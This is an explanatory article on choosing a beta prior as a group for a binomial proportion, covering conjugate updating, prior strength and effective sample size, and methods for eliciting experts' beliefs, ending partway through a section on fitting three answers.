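# Choosing a beta prior as a group before seeing data, and what the choice does to the posterior

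## Priors, yes-or-no data and the beta distribution

In Bayesian statistics, someone estimating an unknown quantity first writes down a probability distribution for it, called the prior, and then revises it when data arrive. If the quantity is a proportion, the usual prior is a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. A group can do the same if its members agree on a and b, and their conclusions will then depend on both that choice and the data.

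Suppose a panel of three people wants to know what share of patients would respond to a new treatment. The pessimist expects about one in five to respond, and the optimist expects about four in five. The third member is undecided and thinks a half is as good a guess as any. Twenty patients then receive the treatment, and 12 respond.

Why not forget the opinions and report 60%? Because 60% describes these twenty patients, and the panel wants to know about all the others. A true share of 50% could easily have produced 12 responses, and so could a true share of 70%. Suppose the members ask how probable it is that more than half of all patients would respond. To answer, they need to know how probable the various shares were to begin with, and no count of responses contains that information. (Significance tests and confidence intervals do without a prior, but they answer a different question,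 about how often a procedure would go wrong over many repetitions.)

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, asked for the chance that the probability of an event lies between two given values, knowing only how often the event has happened and failed. He posed the problem in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, published in 1763 after his death. Richard Price, who sent the essay to the Royal Society, reported in his covering letter that Bayes had thought the problem fairly easy once he had some rule for the chances before any experiment, which we would now call a prior.

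The theorem that now carries Bayes's name shows where such a rule enters. Write θ (theta) for the unknown proportion and y for the number of successes:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y)

The vertical bar means "given". On the right, p(θ) is the prior, and p(y | θ) is the probability of the observed count if the true proportion were θ. Statisticians call p(y | θ) the likelihood when y is held fixed and θ varies. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution the panel should hold once it has the data. The denominator p(y) is the average of the likelihood over all values of θ, weighted by the prior. It is the same for every θ, so it only rescales the result to make the total probability one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Bayes never wrote down the general formula, as Fienberg (2006) points out in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*.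 Bayes solved the special case of an unknown proportion, which is also the panel's case.

### The binomial model

To compute a likelihood, the panel needs a model of how the data arise. The standard model for yes-or-no data is the binomial. It assumes that the trials are independent, so one patient's response does not change the next patient's chance of responding, and that the same proportion θ applies to every trial.

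Under these assumptions any particular sequence of 12 responses and 8 failures has probability θ¹²(1 − θ)⁸, whatever the order, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. There are 125,970 different orders in which 12 responses can fall among 20 patients. In general, with C(n, y) for the number of ways to place y successes among n trials,

p(y | θ) = C(n, y) θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ

For the panel's data, this is about 0.18 at θ = 0.6, where the likelihood is highest, and about 0.12 at θ = 0.5. It is 0.022 at 0.8, where the optimist started, and roughly 0.0001 at the pessimist's 0.2. These numbers measure how well each value of θ fits the data. They are not probabilities of θ, and the area under the likelihood curve is 1/21 rather than 1.

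Both assumptions can fail, and neither failure will show up in the later algebra. If the patients came from two clinics with response rates of 30% and 90%, no single θ would apply to all of them, but a result of 12 out of 20 would still look ordinary. If several patients shared a nurse whose skill affected the outcome, the twenty results would usually carry less information than twenty independent ones.

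The plan for ending an experiment does not affect the posterior, provided that the stopping rule does not itself depend on the unknown parameter (Fink, 1997, *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors*). *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008) records an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which nine failures are followed by one success. An experimenter who had planned ten trials would assign a single success the probability 10θ(1 − θ)⁹. One who had planned to continue until the first success would assign the result the probability θ(1 − θ)⁹. The factor of 10 does not involve θ, so it drops out when the posterior is rescaled, and both experimenters end up with the same beliefs, although a significance test would treat the two cases differently.

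### The beta density

The beta distribution with numbers a and b, or Beta(a, b) for short, has the density

f(θ) = [Γ(a + b) / (Γ(a) Γ(b))] × θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

for θ between 0 and 1. The symbol Γ stands for the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole; for a whole number k, Γ(k) is (k − 1)!. The bracket is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal to one. For Beta(4, 4) it is 7!/(3! × 3!) = 140. All of the shape comes from the two powers. A larger a pushes the curve to the right and a larger b pushes it to the left. The height at a point can exceed 1, since probabilities correspond to areas under the curve and not to heights.

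With a = b = 1 both powers vanish and Beta(1, 1) is a flat line at height 1, the uniform distribution. The panel's three priors look quite different:

- Beta(2, 8), the pessimist's prior, climbs steeply from zero to a peak at 0.125 and then falls away in a long tail to the right. About 98% of its area lies below one half.
- Beta(5, 5), the undecided member's prior, is a symmetric hump around 0.5. It is fairly broad, with about 96% of its area between 0.2 and 0.8.
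- Beta(16, 4), the optimist's prior, is the narrowest and tallest of the three. It peaks at 0.83, its longer tail runs to the left, and only about 0.2% of its area lies below one half.

When a and b both exceed 1, a beta curve peaks at (a − 1)/(a + b − 2). The optimist's curve is narrower because its prior strength, a + b, is 20, compared with 10 for each of the others.

The panel might consider Beta(1, 1) as a way to avoid argument. It is in effect the prior that Bayes used. He imagined a level table on which a ball is equally likely to come to rest anywhere. The position of the first ball fixes θ. A second ball is then thrown n times, and each throw counts as a success if the ball stops on a given side of a line through the first ball's position. Bayes argued that if we know nothing about an event beforehand, we have no reason to expect one number of successes more than another. On his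 table every number of successes is equally likely, so with twenty throws each count from 0 to 20 has probability 1/21.

The panel members have, or believe they have, reasons to expect some counts more than others, and a flat prior leaves those reasons out. A flat prior is also still an opinion, with implications that few people who claim to know nothing would volunteer. For example, anyone who holds Beta(1, 1) for θ must also believe, with probability one half, that the chance of two responses in a row is below a quarter, because θ² is below a quarter exactly when θ is below a half.

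Statisticians call a and b hyperparameters. In the binomial model, θ is the parameter, the unknown number that the panel is trying to learn, while a and b belong to the prior and describe beliefs about θ. Fink says the separate name is used to avoid confusing the two. The panel has to choose a and b before it uses data from patients to learn about θ. *Beta-Binomial Model*, a set of teaching notes, points out that a and b need not be whole numbers, so Beta(2.5, 7.1) is a valid prior.

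### The updating rule

The beta density and the binomial likelihood have the same form, a power of θ times a power of 1 − θ, and this makes the update very short. Leave out every factor that does not involve θ. Then

prior: θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

likelihood: θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ

prior × likelihood: θᵃ⁺ʸ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ʸ⁻¹

The last line has the shape of a beta density, with a + y in place of a and b + n − y in place of b. Only one constant makes the area under that shape equal to one, and the formula for the beta density already includes it, so we don't have to compute the denominator in Bayes' theorem. With y successes in n trials, we update a Beta(a, b) prior by adding the successes to a and the failures to b, which gives a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior.

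Suppose the panel adopts Beta(4, 4) as its consensus prior. The prior is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)³ and the likelihood to θ¹²(1 − θ)⁸. Their product is θ¹⁵(1 − θ)¹¹, so the posterior is Beta(16, 12). It peaks at 15/26, or about 0.58, between the prior's peak at 0.5 and the observed proportion of 0.6.

Before the data, the panel's curve was a little higher at θ = 0.5 (2.19) than at θ = 0.6 (1.94). The likelihoods at these values are 0.120 and 0.180. Multiplying each height by its likelihood gives 0.263 and 0.348, so 0.6 is now the more plausible of the two, by a factor of about 1.3. The panel's original question was how likely it was that more than half of all patients would respond. That probability was 50% under Beta(4, 4), by symmetry, and is about 78% under Beta(16, 12).

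The posterior is also a beta distribution, so it can serve as the prior for the next batch of data. If the panel had analysed the data after the first ten patients, with 7 responses, its posterior would have been Beta(11, 7). Updating on the remaining ten patients, with 5 responses, would then have given Beta(16, 12), the same posterior as before.

*The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a textbook chapter, applies the rule to Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which 26 of 40 participants administered what they took to be the maximum electric shock. In the chapter's example, a hypothetical psychologist had expected very few people to obey and held a Beta(1, 10) prior, which peaks at 0. Updating on the data gives Beta(27, 24), which peaks at 0.53. The example gives an idea of how far a confident-looking prior can move when its strength is only 11.

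### Conjugate priors and what a beta cannot express

A family of priors is conjugate to a likelihood if the posterior always belongs to the same family as the prior. The beta family is conjugate to the binomial likelihood. Special cases had been around since at least the nineteenth century, but Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the general theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Critics had told them that statistics with subjective probabilities was too hard to carry out, so, as Raiffa told Fienberg, they looked for priors that they could update by simple algebra.

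Difficulty of computation was a serious objection at the time, because for most combinations of prior and likelihood the denominator in Bayes' theorem is an integral with no neat solution. Computers now do most of that work, so a panel could use nearly any curve as its prior. The beta still suits a group because its members have to agree on only two numbers, and any of them can check the update on paper.

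Conjugacy alone does not single out the beta family. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, show this with a coin. Multiplying every beta density by the same positive, bounded function h(θ) and rescaling gives a new family that is also closed under updating, because h stays fixed while a and b change as usual. Beta priors have the additional property that the posterior mean is a straight-line function of the number of successes. But for a fixed number of trials n, any prior that agrees with a beta in its first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on) shares this property. The choice of a beta is therefore a convenience, justified only if the prior describes what people believe. Fink likewise insists that a conjugate prior is of practical use only if the family is flexible enough to model the experimenter's actual knowledge.

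The beta distribution is sometimes not flexible enough. A fourth panel member might think that the treatment depends on a disputed biological mechanism. She expects about 80% of patients to respond if the mechanism is real and about 20% if it is not, and she finds hardly anything in between credible. No beta distribution can represent this belief, because none has two peaks between 0 and 1. The slope of the beta density is zero where (a − 1)/θ = (b − 1)/(1 − θ), and unless the curve is flat, that equation has at most one solution between 0 and 1. The solution is the single peak when a and b are both above 1, and the lowest point of a U-shaped curve when both are below 1. *Bayes I*, a set of lecture slides, shows the symmetric U-shape, with its high points at 0 and 1. The fourth member would have to choose between a peak at 0.5, in the region she rules out, and a U that favours responses from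 nearly nobody or nearly everybody.

A beta prior also cannot express certainty that θ is at least 0.3, because it gives some probability to every stretch of the interval, however short. It cannot put positive probability on a single exact value either, which someone who suspects that a coin is perfectly fair might want to do. And because it has only two hyperparameters, fixing the centre and the spread also fixes the tails.

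A fairly easy remedy for the fourth member is a mixture, which is a weighted average of two or more beta densities, such as one with a peak near 0.2 and another with a peak near 0.8. Fink notes that mixtures of conjugate priors are also conjugate. Each component follows the updating rule, and the weights shift towards the components under which the observed data were more probable. Bayesian Spectacles' *This Prior Distribution is Fine* gives an example in which four forecasters each had a prior for the blogger's "bacon proclivity" in making pancakes. Each forecaster began with a weight of one quarter, and the combined curve had an irregular shape that no single beta could match. After eight pancakes, weight had shifted from the two forecasters who had predicted worse to the other two.

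## Reading the mean and the strength of a beta prior

Few people have opinions about a and b. They do have opinions about where a proportion probably lies and how sure they are of it, and a and b translate into both. For Beta(a, b),

mean: m = a/(a + b)

mode: (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), if a and b both exceed 1

variance: m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)

The mean is the average value of θ under the prior, and also the probability that the next trial succeeds. The mode is the value of θ where the curve peaks. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far θ typically lies from the mean. For a fixed mean, a larger a + b gives a narrower curve, so this sum is used as the prior's strength.

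| Prior | Mean | Strength | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 10 | 0.121 |
| Undecided, Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 10 | 0.151 |
| Optimist, Beta(16, 4) | 0.80 | 20 | 0.087 |
| Consensus, Beta(4, 4) | 0.50 | 8 | 0.167 |

The pessimist and the undecided member have priors of equal strength, but the undecided member's curve is wider because the factor m(1 − m) in the variance is largest when the mean m is one half and shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1. The width alone is therefore not enough to determine the strength. Given both the mean and the standard deviation, the strength is m(1 − m)/sd² − 1, a is the mean times the strength, and b is the strength minus a.

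The mean and the mode also differ when a prior is lopsided. The pessimist's prior has a mean of 0.20 but peaks at 0.125, so a member who says "about one in five" should make clear whether that is the mean or the mode. Priors of equal strength can also have different shapes. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* compares Beta(1, 1), Beta(1.4, 0.6) and Beta(1.8, 0.2), which all have strength 2. The first is flat, while the other two rise without limit as θ approaches 1.

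### The posterior mean as a weighted average

After y successes in n trials the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y), with mean (a + y)/(a + b + n). This fraction splits into two parts:

(a + y)/(a + b + n) = [(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × [a/(a + b)] + [n/(a + b + n)] × [y/n]

a + b cancels in the first product and n cancels in the second, leaving the two parts of the original fraction. The posterior mean is therefore a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion. With the panel's consensus prior and 12 responses in 20 patients, the prior mean of 0.50 has weight 8/28 and the observed proportion of 0.60 has weight 20/28. The weighted average is 0.571, which is also the mean of Beta(16, 12).

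The data's weight is proportional to n and the prior's to a + b, so a + b can be read as a number of observations. A Beta(4, 4) prior has the same effect on the posterior mean as eight earlier patients, four of whom responded. Morita, Thall and Müller (2010), in *Evaluating the Impact of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Biostatistics*, explain this reading with a thought experiment that starts from a Beta(a/c, b/c) prior, where c is very large. This prior has the same mean as Beta(a, b) but almost no strength. After a successes and b failures, the posterior is almost exactly Beta(a, b).

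The number expresses the panel's confidence as a count of patients, though nobody has to have seen these patients. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials in very rare diseases* recommends showing the number to experts so that they can see what their answers imply.

### Where the count starts

The thought experiment starts near Beta(0, 0), the Haldane prior, which is a limiting case and not a real distribution because the area under its curve is infinite. Someone who takes the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), to represent knowing nothing would start there instead, and would need only three successes and three failures to reach Beta(4, 4). From that starting point, the consensus prior is worth a + b − 2 = 6 patients, not 8. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes a third starting point, Beta(1/3,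 1/3), which makes the count a + b − 2/3.

The right count for the prior's strength depends on which summary of the posterior we use. The usual convention, a + b, fits the mean. The posterior mode is also a weighted average, of the prior mode and the observed proportion, but the prior's weight is proportional to a + b − 2. For the panel, the posterior mode is 6/26 of 0.50 plus 20/26 of 0.60, or 0.577, which is the peak of Beta(16, 12). Kerman shows that the posterior median follows nearly the same rule, with a + b − 2/3.

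The choice of count hardly matters for the optimist's prior, because 18 and 20 observations lead to much the same judgement. It matters a great deal for a weak prior such as Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is worth three observations on one count and one on another.

### Uniform and Jeffreys priors when successes are few

The uniform prior adds one success and one failure to the data by the a + b count, so the posterior mean is (y + 1)/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), adds half a success and half a failure, so the posterior mean is (y + 0.5)/(n + 1). It comes from a rule by Harold Jeffreys that leads to the same beliefs whether we apply it to a proportion, its square or its odds, a property the uniform prior lacks.

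With 12 responses in 20 patients, an observed rate of 0.600, the posterior mean is 0.591 under the uniform prior and 0.595 under the Jeffreys prior. These means differ too little for a panel to argue over. But if only three patients had been treated and none had responded, the posterior mean would be 0.20 under the uniform prior and 0.125 under the Jeffreys prior.

Rare events are more troublesome, because a larger trial does not remove the difference between priors. Kerman gives the example of one event among 40 patients. The posterior probability that the true rate exceeds the observed 1 in 40 is 0.73 under the uniform prior, 0.57 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.37 under the Haldane prior. If the trial grows but the number of events stays at one, the probability under the uniform prior settles near 0.74, well away from one half. This is because the uniform prior in effect adds one event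 to the one observed, which is a large addition however many patients had none.

When a trial records no events, the data contain no evidence that the rate θ is above zero, so any support for a higher rate in the posterior comes from the prior. In a large trial of n patients, the 95% upper bound (the value θ has a 95% chance of falling below) is about 3/n under the uniform prior and about half that under Kerman's Beta(1/3, 1/3). The Haldane prior doesn't avoid the problem, because with no events its posterior is not a proper distribution. The choice among "noninformative" priors can therefore substantially change a panel's estimate of the risk of a rare side effect.

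### Priors that have no a + b

The fourth panel member, who expects a response rate near either 80% or 20%, needs a mixture prior, such as one that gives equal weight to Beta(16, 4) and Beta(4, 16). Each component has strength 20, but the mixture has no a and b of its own, so we can't add them to find how many observations it is worth.

Statisticians describe the strength of a prior with an effective sample size. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* gives the general method, which is to find how many extra observations a vague prior would need for its posterior to come as close as possible to the posterior from the prior being measured. The user chooses how to measure closeness, and different choices can give very different effective sample sizes.

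The best-known version, from Morita, Thall and Müller's *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (2008), starts with a second prior that has the same mean as the original but a much larger variance. They update this second prior on k hypothetical observations, averaging over the data that the original prior predicts. They then compare the curvature of the log density of the result with that of the original prior, both at the prior mean. The effective sample size is the k that gives the closest match. For Beta(3, 7) this gives 10, which is the accepted answer. That agreement supports the method less than it seems to, because Morita and colleagues tried several other measures of distance and kept the one that best reproduced the accepted answers. They also stress that the effective sample size depends on both the prior and the likelihood, so one prior can have different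 effective sample sizes in different models.

Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, compare this method with others. One of them, the variance-ratio method, compares the variance of the prior with the variance of an estimate from real data. Their own proposal, the expected local-information-ratio or ELIR, divides the bend of the log prior at each value of θ by the information in a single observation, and then averages the result over the prior. For a beta prior with a and b above 1, all three methods give a + b. For the fourth member's mixture they give:

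- about 1.6 by the variance ratio, because two peaks so far apart make the variance very large
- 0 by the 2008 method, because the curve has a valley at its mean of 0.5
- about 19 by ELIR, because nearly all of the probability lies near one peak or the other, and there the curve is almost as sharp as a single beta of strength 20

The fourth member knows almost nothing about whether the response rate is high or low, but knows quite a lot about what it would be in either case. No single number can express both that uncertainty and that knowledge, which is a good reason to show a group the curve as well as the count.

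Neuenschwander and colleagues offer a test, called predictive consistency, for choosing among the methods. If we add N observations of the kind the prior predicts, the effective sample size should rise by N on average. ELIR passes this test, and the rival methods fail it. In one example with normally distributed data and a heavy-tailed prior, the 2008 method gave the prior an effective sample size of 150. After 1,000 simulated observations, the average total was only 1,062 instead of 1,150. ELIR gave the same prior an effective sample size of 60 before the data, and still 60 afterward once the 1,000 observations were subtracted from the total.

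The disagreement affects real trials. In a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, the investigators gave only six patients a placebo because they could draw on eight earlier trials with 513 placebo patients. Response rates had varied from 12% to 37% across those trials, so the investigators could not give the earlier patients full weight. Neuenschwander and colleagues approximated the prior from those trials by a single beta, a mixture of two betas and a mixture of three. The three approximations had almost identical means and standard deviations, but the 2008 method gave them effective sample sizes of 26, 57 and 91 patients, while ELIR gave 26, 36 and 38.

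The manual page *Effective Sample Size for a Conjugate Prior*, from the statistics package RBesT, describes the 2008 method as liberal and a method based on the mean and standard deviation as conservative. RBesT uses ELIR by default, and *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) also uses it for its mixture priors. But ELIR does not settle which beta prior should count as zero observations. It gives the uniform prior an effective sample size of 0 on the proportion scale and 2 on the log-odds scale, and it gives no value for the Jeffreys prior on the proportion scale.

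### Priors that clash with the likelihood

None of the definitions so far depends on the observed data. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2021), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, object that a prior's location relative to the data is usually its most important feature. In the weighted average, for example, the consensus prior has weight 8/28 and pulls the posterior mean 0.03 away from the observed proportion if that proportion is 0.60, but 0.13 away if it is 0.95, even though the prior's strength is 8 in both cases.

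A badly placed prior can also make an estimate worse than no prior would. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior-likelihood discordance*, describe such a prior as one that subtracts information, and they allow its effective sample size to be negative. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, also get negative values, but with a different method. They compute a test statistic from n observations plus the prior, then find how many observations without a prior would give a statistic of the same average size. The prior's effective sample size is that number minus n, so it is negative when fewer than n observations would be enough.

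In one of their simulations, the true proportion was 0.7 and there were 100 observations. The prior was Beta(10, 10), which has a mean of 0.5 and a strength of 20. It was worth −25 observations by the new method and −6 by the method of Reimherr and his co-authors, which means it did harm, but the 2008 method still gave 20. A prior with the same mean but a strength of 5 did no harm, and was worth about 5.3, 4.1 and 5 observations by the same three methods.

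The exact figures deserve some caution. When the prior mean was exactly right and the strength was 1, the method of Wang and colleagues returned about −3, which is hard to interpret as damage. Jones and colleagues measure how far the prior moved the conclusion, and their measure rises when prior and data disagree, while the other two fall. Wang and colleagues measure whether the prior helped, which depends on the true proportion. The panel doesn't know that proportion and has only a + b to go on when it chooses a prior.

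### Strength beside the planned number of trials

How much a prior strength of 20 matters depends on the amount of data. If 60% of 2,000 patients respond, the optimist's Beta(16, 4) prior has 1% of the weight, and the posterior mean is 0.602. If 60% of 10 patients respond, the prior has two thirds of the weight, and the posterior mean is 0.733, closer to the prior mean of 0.8 than to the observed 0.6. For a data set of ten, Morita and colleagues consider a prior effective sample size of 1 reasonable and say that the prior dominates at 20.

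An analyst can easily choose a dominant prior by accident. Morita and colleagues re-examined an analysis of lung damage in 38 newborn rabbits, in which the analyst had tried several supposedly noninformative priors. The tightest prior carried as much information as data from 36.6 rabbits, about as much as the whole experiment.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), suggests dividing the prior's effective sample size by either the planned trial size or the sum of the two. With the panel's 20 patients, the second ratio is 29% for the consensus prior and would be 50% for the optimist's. With 200 patients, the consensus prior's ratio would fall to 4%.

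When events are rare, this ratio understates the prior's influence. With 40 patients, a uniform prior makes up only 5% of the total a + b + n, but if one patient has the event, the prior nearly doubles the estimated rate, from 2.5% to 4.8%. For rare events, the panel should therefore compare a with the number of events it expects, as well as a + b with n.

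## Turning one person's judgements into a beta prior

A panel member's estimate that about one in five patients will respond is not enough to determine a beta prior. Beta(0.2, 0.8), Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) all have a mean of 0.20, but the same data would shift them by very different amounts. Fixing a and b takes a second judgement that adds information to the first, and at least one of the two must be about spread. If a member gives both a mean and a median of 0.50, for example, we learn only that a equals b.

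Statisticians call this structured questioning elicitation. A facilitator asks the questions, fits a beta curve to the answers, and shows it to the member for correction. Which questions are worth asking depends on what people can judge. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes some of the psychological evidence. In 1961 Shuford projected grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each and asked the audience what proportion was red. In this and similar experiments, the average estimate was usually within 5% of the truth. When Peterson and Miller (1964) used lopsided samples, their subjects estimated the median and the mode reasonably well but placed the mean too close to the median. People also estimate variances and the extreme tails of a distribution badly.

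Shuford's audience could see the squares, whereas a panel member has no sample to look at. Dstl acknowledges this difference but expects means and variances to be hard to judge in both situations. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, likewise report broad agreement that asking for a mode or median is better than asking for a mean.

### A most likely value and a quantile

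Suppose a member thinks that 0.70 is the most likely response rate and is 75% sure that the rate exceeds 0.50. The first answer is the mode. The second is a quantile, a value that the proportion falls below with a stated probability, here 25%. (The specialists who met to plan MYPAN, a trial in a rare childhood disease, answered this pair of questions.)

Write t for a + b − 2. Any beta curve with its peak at 0.70 has

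a = 1 + 0.7t and b = 1 + 0.3t

so only t remains to be found. At t = 0 the curve is flat, and the probability of a rate above one half is 50%. At t = 10 the prior is Beta(8, 4) and the probability is 89%. No simple formula gives the t in between, but a computer can search for it, and at t ≈ 3.7 the probability is 75%. The prior is about Beta(3.6, 2.1).

The mean of this prior is 3.6/5.7, or 0.63, although the member said 0.70. For any beta with a peak,

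mean = [t/(t + 2)] × mode + [2/(t + 2)] × ½

so the mean lies between the mode and one half, and it lies closer to one half when the prior is weak. A panel that wrote 0.70 into its plans as the expected response rate would be overstating what this member believes.

The phrase "most likely" causes a further problem. Dstl tells facilitators to ask for the most likely proportion when they want the median, so as not to confuse the expert. If the belief is lopsided, this can change the prior a great deal. Here are the same two answers under three readings of 0.70:

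| 0.70 taken as | Prior (approximate) | Mean | Strength | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Beta(3.6, 2.1) | 0.63 | 5.7 | 0.70 |
| Median | Beta(2.1, 1.1) | 0.66 | 3.2 | above 0.9 |
| Mean | Beta(1.1, 0.5) | 0.70 | 1.6 | none; the curve rises without limit towards 1 |

The means differ by only 0.07, but the prior is more than three times as strong under the first reading as under the last. A facilitator who wants a median should ask for the value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below.

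*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference with a Dirichlet prior* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017) also starts from the mode, but pairs it with an interval that the expert is "virtually certain" contains the true proportion, which it takes to mean a probability of about 99%. The search for t then works as before. But a 99% interval depends on the far tails, which people judge poorly, while a 75% question stays nearer the middle of the curve.

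### Quartiles, tertiles and chips

In the quartile method, the facilitator asks the member for the range of feasible values and then for the median. The member then splits the range below the median into two equally likely parts, and does the same above it. Dstl suggests explaining this as a bet in which the member should be equally happy to stake £10 on either part. A pessimist whose beliefs matched Beta(2, 8) would give quartiles of 0.11, 0.18 and 0.27.

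Quartiles can be hard to explain. When Dstl tried the method in 2011, asking four analysts for the road distance between Wembley Stadium and Old Trafford, the analysts had trouble at first understanding the lower and upper quartiles. Tertiles may be easier to grasp because they divide the range into three equally likely parts. In Dstl's example, an expert gives a median of 20% and tertiles of 15% and 24%, and the best-fitting curve is a beta with mean 0.21 and standard deviation 0.10. A beta over the full range from 0 to 1 with that mean and standard deviation is about Beta(3.3, 12.3).

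The facilitator can instead name a value and ask the member for a probability, as in "How likely is it that fewer than 30% would respond?" Mikkola and colleagues cite an experiment by Abbas and colleagues (2008) in which 103 judges answered both kinds of question. Asking for values at fixed probabilities did slightly but consistently better on measures including accuracy and precision. The advantage was too small to rule out asking for probabilities if a member finds them more natural.

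The roulette method lets a member express probabilities by placing chips, without having to state them. The facilitator divides the range into bins, usually ten, and the member distributes 10 to 20 chips among them. Each bin's share of the chips is its probability. With 20 chips, an optimist who held Beta(16, 4) would put roughly 2 between 0.6 and 0.7, 7 between 0.7 and 0.8, 9 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 2 above 0.9.

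Chips are coarse, so they give an unreliable estimate of the prior's strength. If we treat each chip as sitting at the middle of its bin, the optimist's chips have a mean of 0.805 and a standard deviation of 0.080, which gives a strength of about 23. If we move one of the twenty chips from the 0.7–0.8 bin to the 0.5–0.6 bin, where the member has least to go on, the mean hardly changes, at 0.795, but the strength drops to 16, the equivalent of seven fewer patients.

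### A mean and a standard deviation

If a member can supply a mean and a standard deviation, no search is needed. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for building and checking priors, works through an expert who expects a response rate of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The strength is

0.35 × 0.65/0.10² − 1 = 21.75

so a = 0.35 × 21.75 = 7.6 and b = 0.65 × 21.75 = 14.1. The resulting Beta(7.6, 14.1) puts 95% of its probability between 0.17 and 0.56.

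The arithmetic is easy, but both questions are hard to answer. The mean can be found indirectly, because it is also the probability that the next trial succeeds. *Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023) describes how to measure such a probability with a partly shaded wheel. The facilitator asks the member whether they would rather bet that the next patient responds or that the wheel stops in the shaded part, then changes the shaded area until the member is indifferent. The shaded fraction of the wheel is then the mean.

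Nothing comparable exists for the standard deviation, and small errors in it matter. If Penn's expert had said 0.08, the strength would have been 34.5, compared with 14.8 for an answer of 0.12. The method makes more sense when the standard deviation is calculated, for example from the spread of results in earlier trials, than when someone estimates it by judgement.

### Questions about samples

In two other methods, the member answers questions about patients instead of curves. In the equivalent prior sample method, the member gives a mean and then says how many observations his or her knowledge is worth. That number is the strength of the prior. Someone who says "0.40, and I feel as if I had seen 15 patients" has a Beta(6, 9) prior.

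The hypothetical future sample method gets at the strength indirectly. The member gives a mean, imagines a particular result, and gives a new mean. Suppose someone at 0.50 would move to 0.60 after seeing 8 successes in 10. With s for the strength, the updating rule requires

(0.50s + 8)/(s + 10) = 0.60

which gives 0.50s + 8 = 0.60s + 6, and so s = 20. The prior is Beta(10, 10). In general, for a move from m to m′ after y successes in n trials, s = (y − nm′)/(m′ − m).

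This strength is very sensitive to the second answer. It would be 15 if the member had said 0.62, and 27.5 if they had said 0.58. Heckerman illustrates the method with a single imaginary trial, which makes the strength even more sensitive. One success would move a Beta(10, 10) prior from 0.50 to 0.524. A member who rounded that to 0.52 would appear to have a strength of 24, and one who rounded it to 0.53 a strength of 16.

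The method also assumes that people revise their opinions according to Bayes' theorem. Howe, Perfors and colleagues, in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, summarise earlier research in which people tended to give too little weight both to new evidence and to their prior beliefs, depending on the person and the situation. Underweighting the evidence makes the estimated prior strength too high, while underweighting the prior makes it too low. For example, someone whose knowledge is worth 10 patients should move from 0.50 to 0.65 after 8 successes in 10. If they give the new evidence too little weight and move only to 0.60, the formula gives a strength of 20, twice the correct value. If they give their prior too little weight and move to 0.75, it gives a strength of 2.

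In *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967), Winkler asked 31 subjects about unknown proportions in four ways: through quantiles, the shape of the density, an equivalent prior sample and hypothetical future samples. The priors that one person gave under different methods often disagreed, and the two methods based on samples tended to produce narrower ones. Winkler thought that people have knowledge about a proportion but no ready-made distribution in their heads. Answering questions helps them turn that knowledge into a distribution, so different questions can reasonably lead to different results. He therefore did not conclude from the disagreement that some of the methods had failed to find the true prior.

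Crosby later compared quantile questions with the equivalent prior sample method among senior auditors. The two methods showed no statistically significant difference in means, medians or overall measures of variability, but the distance between the quartiles differed somewhat. This fits the pattern so far, in which people usually give similar estimates of a proportion however they are asked, but are less consistent about how sure they are.

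In another method, from Chaloner and Duncan (1983), a member gives the most likely number of successes in a future run of trials, then judges how probable the neighbouring numbers are by comparison. Gavasakar (1988), in *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution*, simulated experts who make errors and found this method more sensitive to the errors than one based on imaginary results. Under Beta(4, 4), the most likely number of responses among 20 patients is 10, and 11 responses are 97.9% as probable. Under Beta(10, 10), they are 95.7% as probable. A member would have to distinguish between these percentages to show whether the prior is worth 8 patients or 20, which may explain the method's sensitivity.

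### Why the facilitator asks a third question

Two answers nearly always fit some beta exactly, so the curve will look just as good if the member misunderstood one of the questions. A third answer can reveal the mistake because it may be inconsistent with the other two.

Penn gives an example with an expert who sees a 25% chance that the response rate is below 0.20, a 60% chance that it is below 0.35, and an 80% chance that it is below 0.50. Two hyperparameters cannot in general satisfy three conditions, so the software looks for the closest compromise. A common choice is to minimise the sum of squared differences,

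Σ [F(xᵢ) − pᵢ]²

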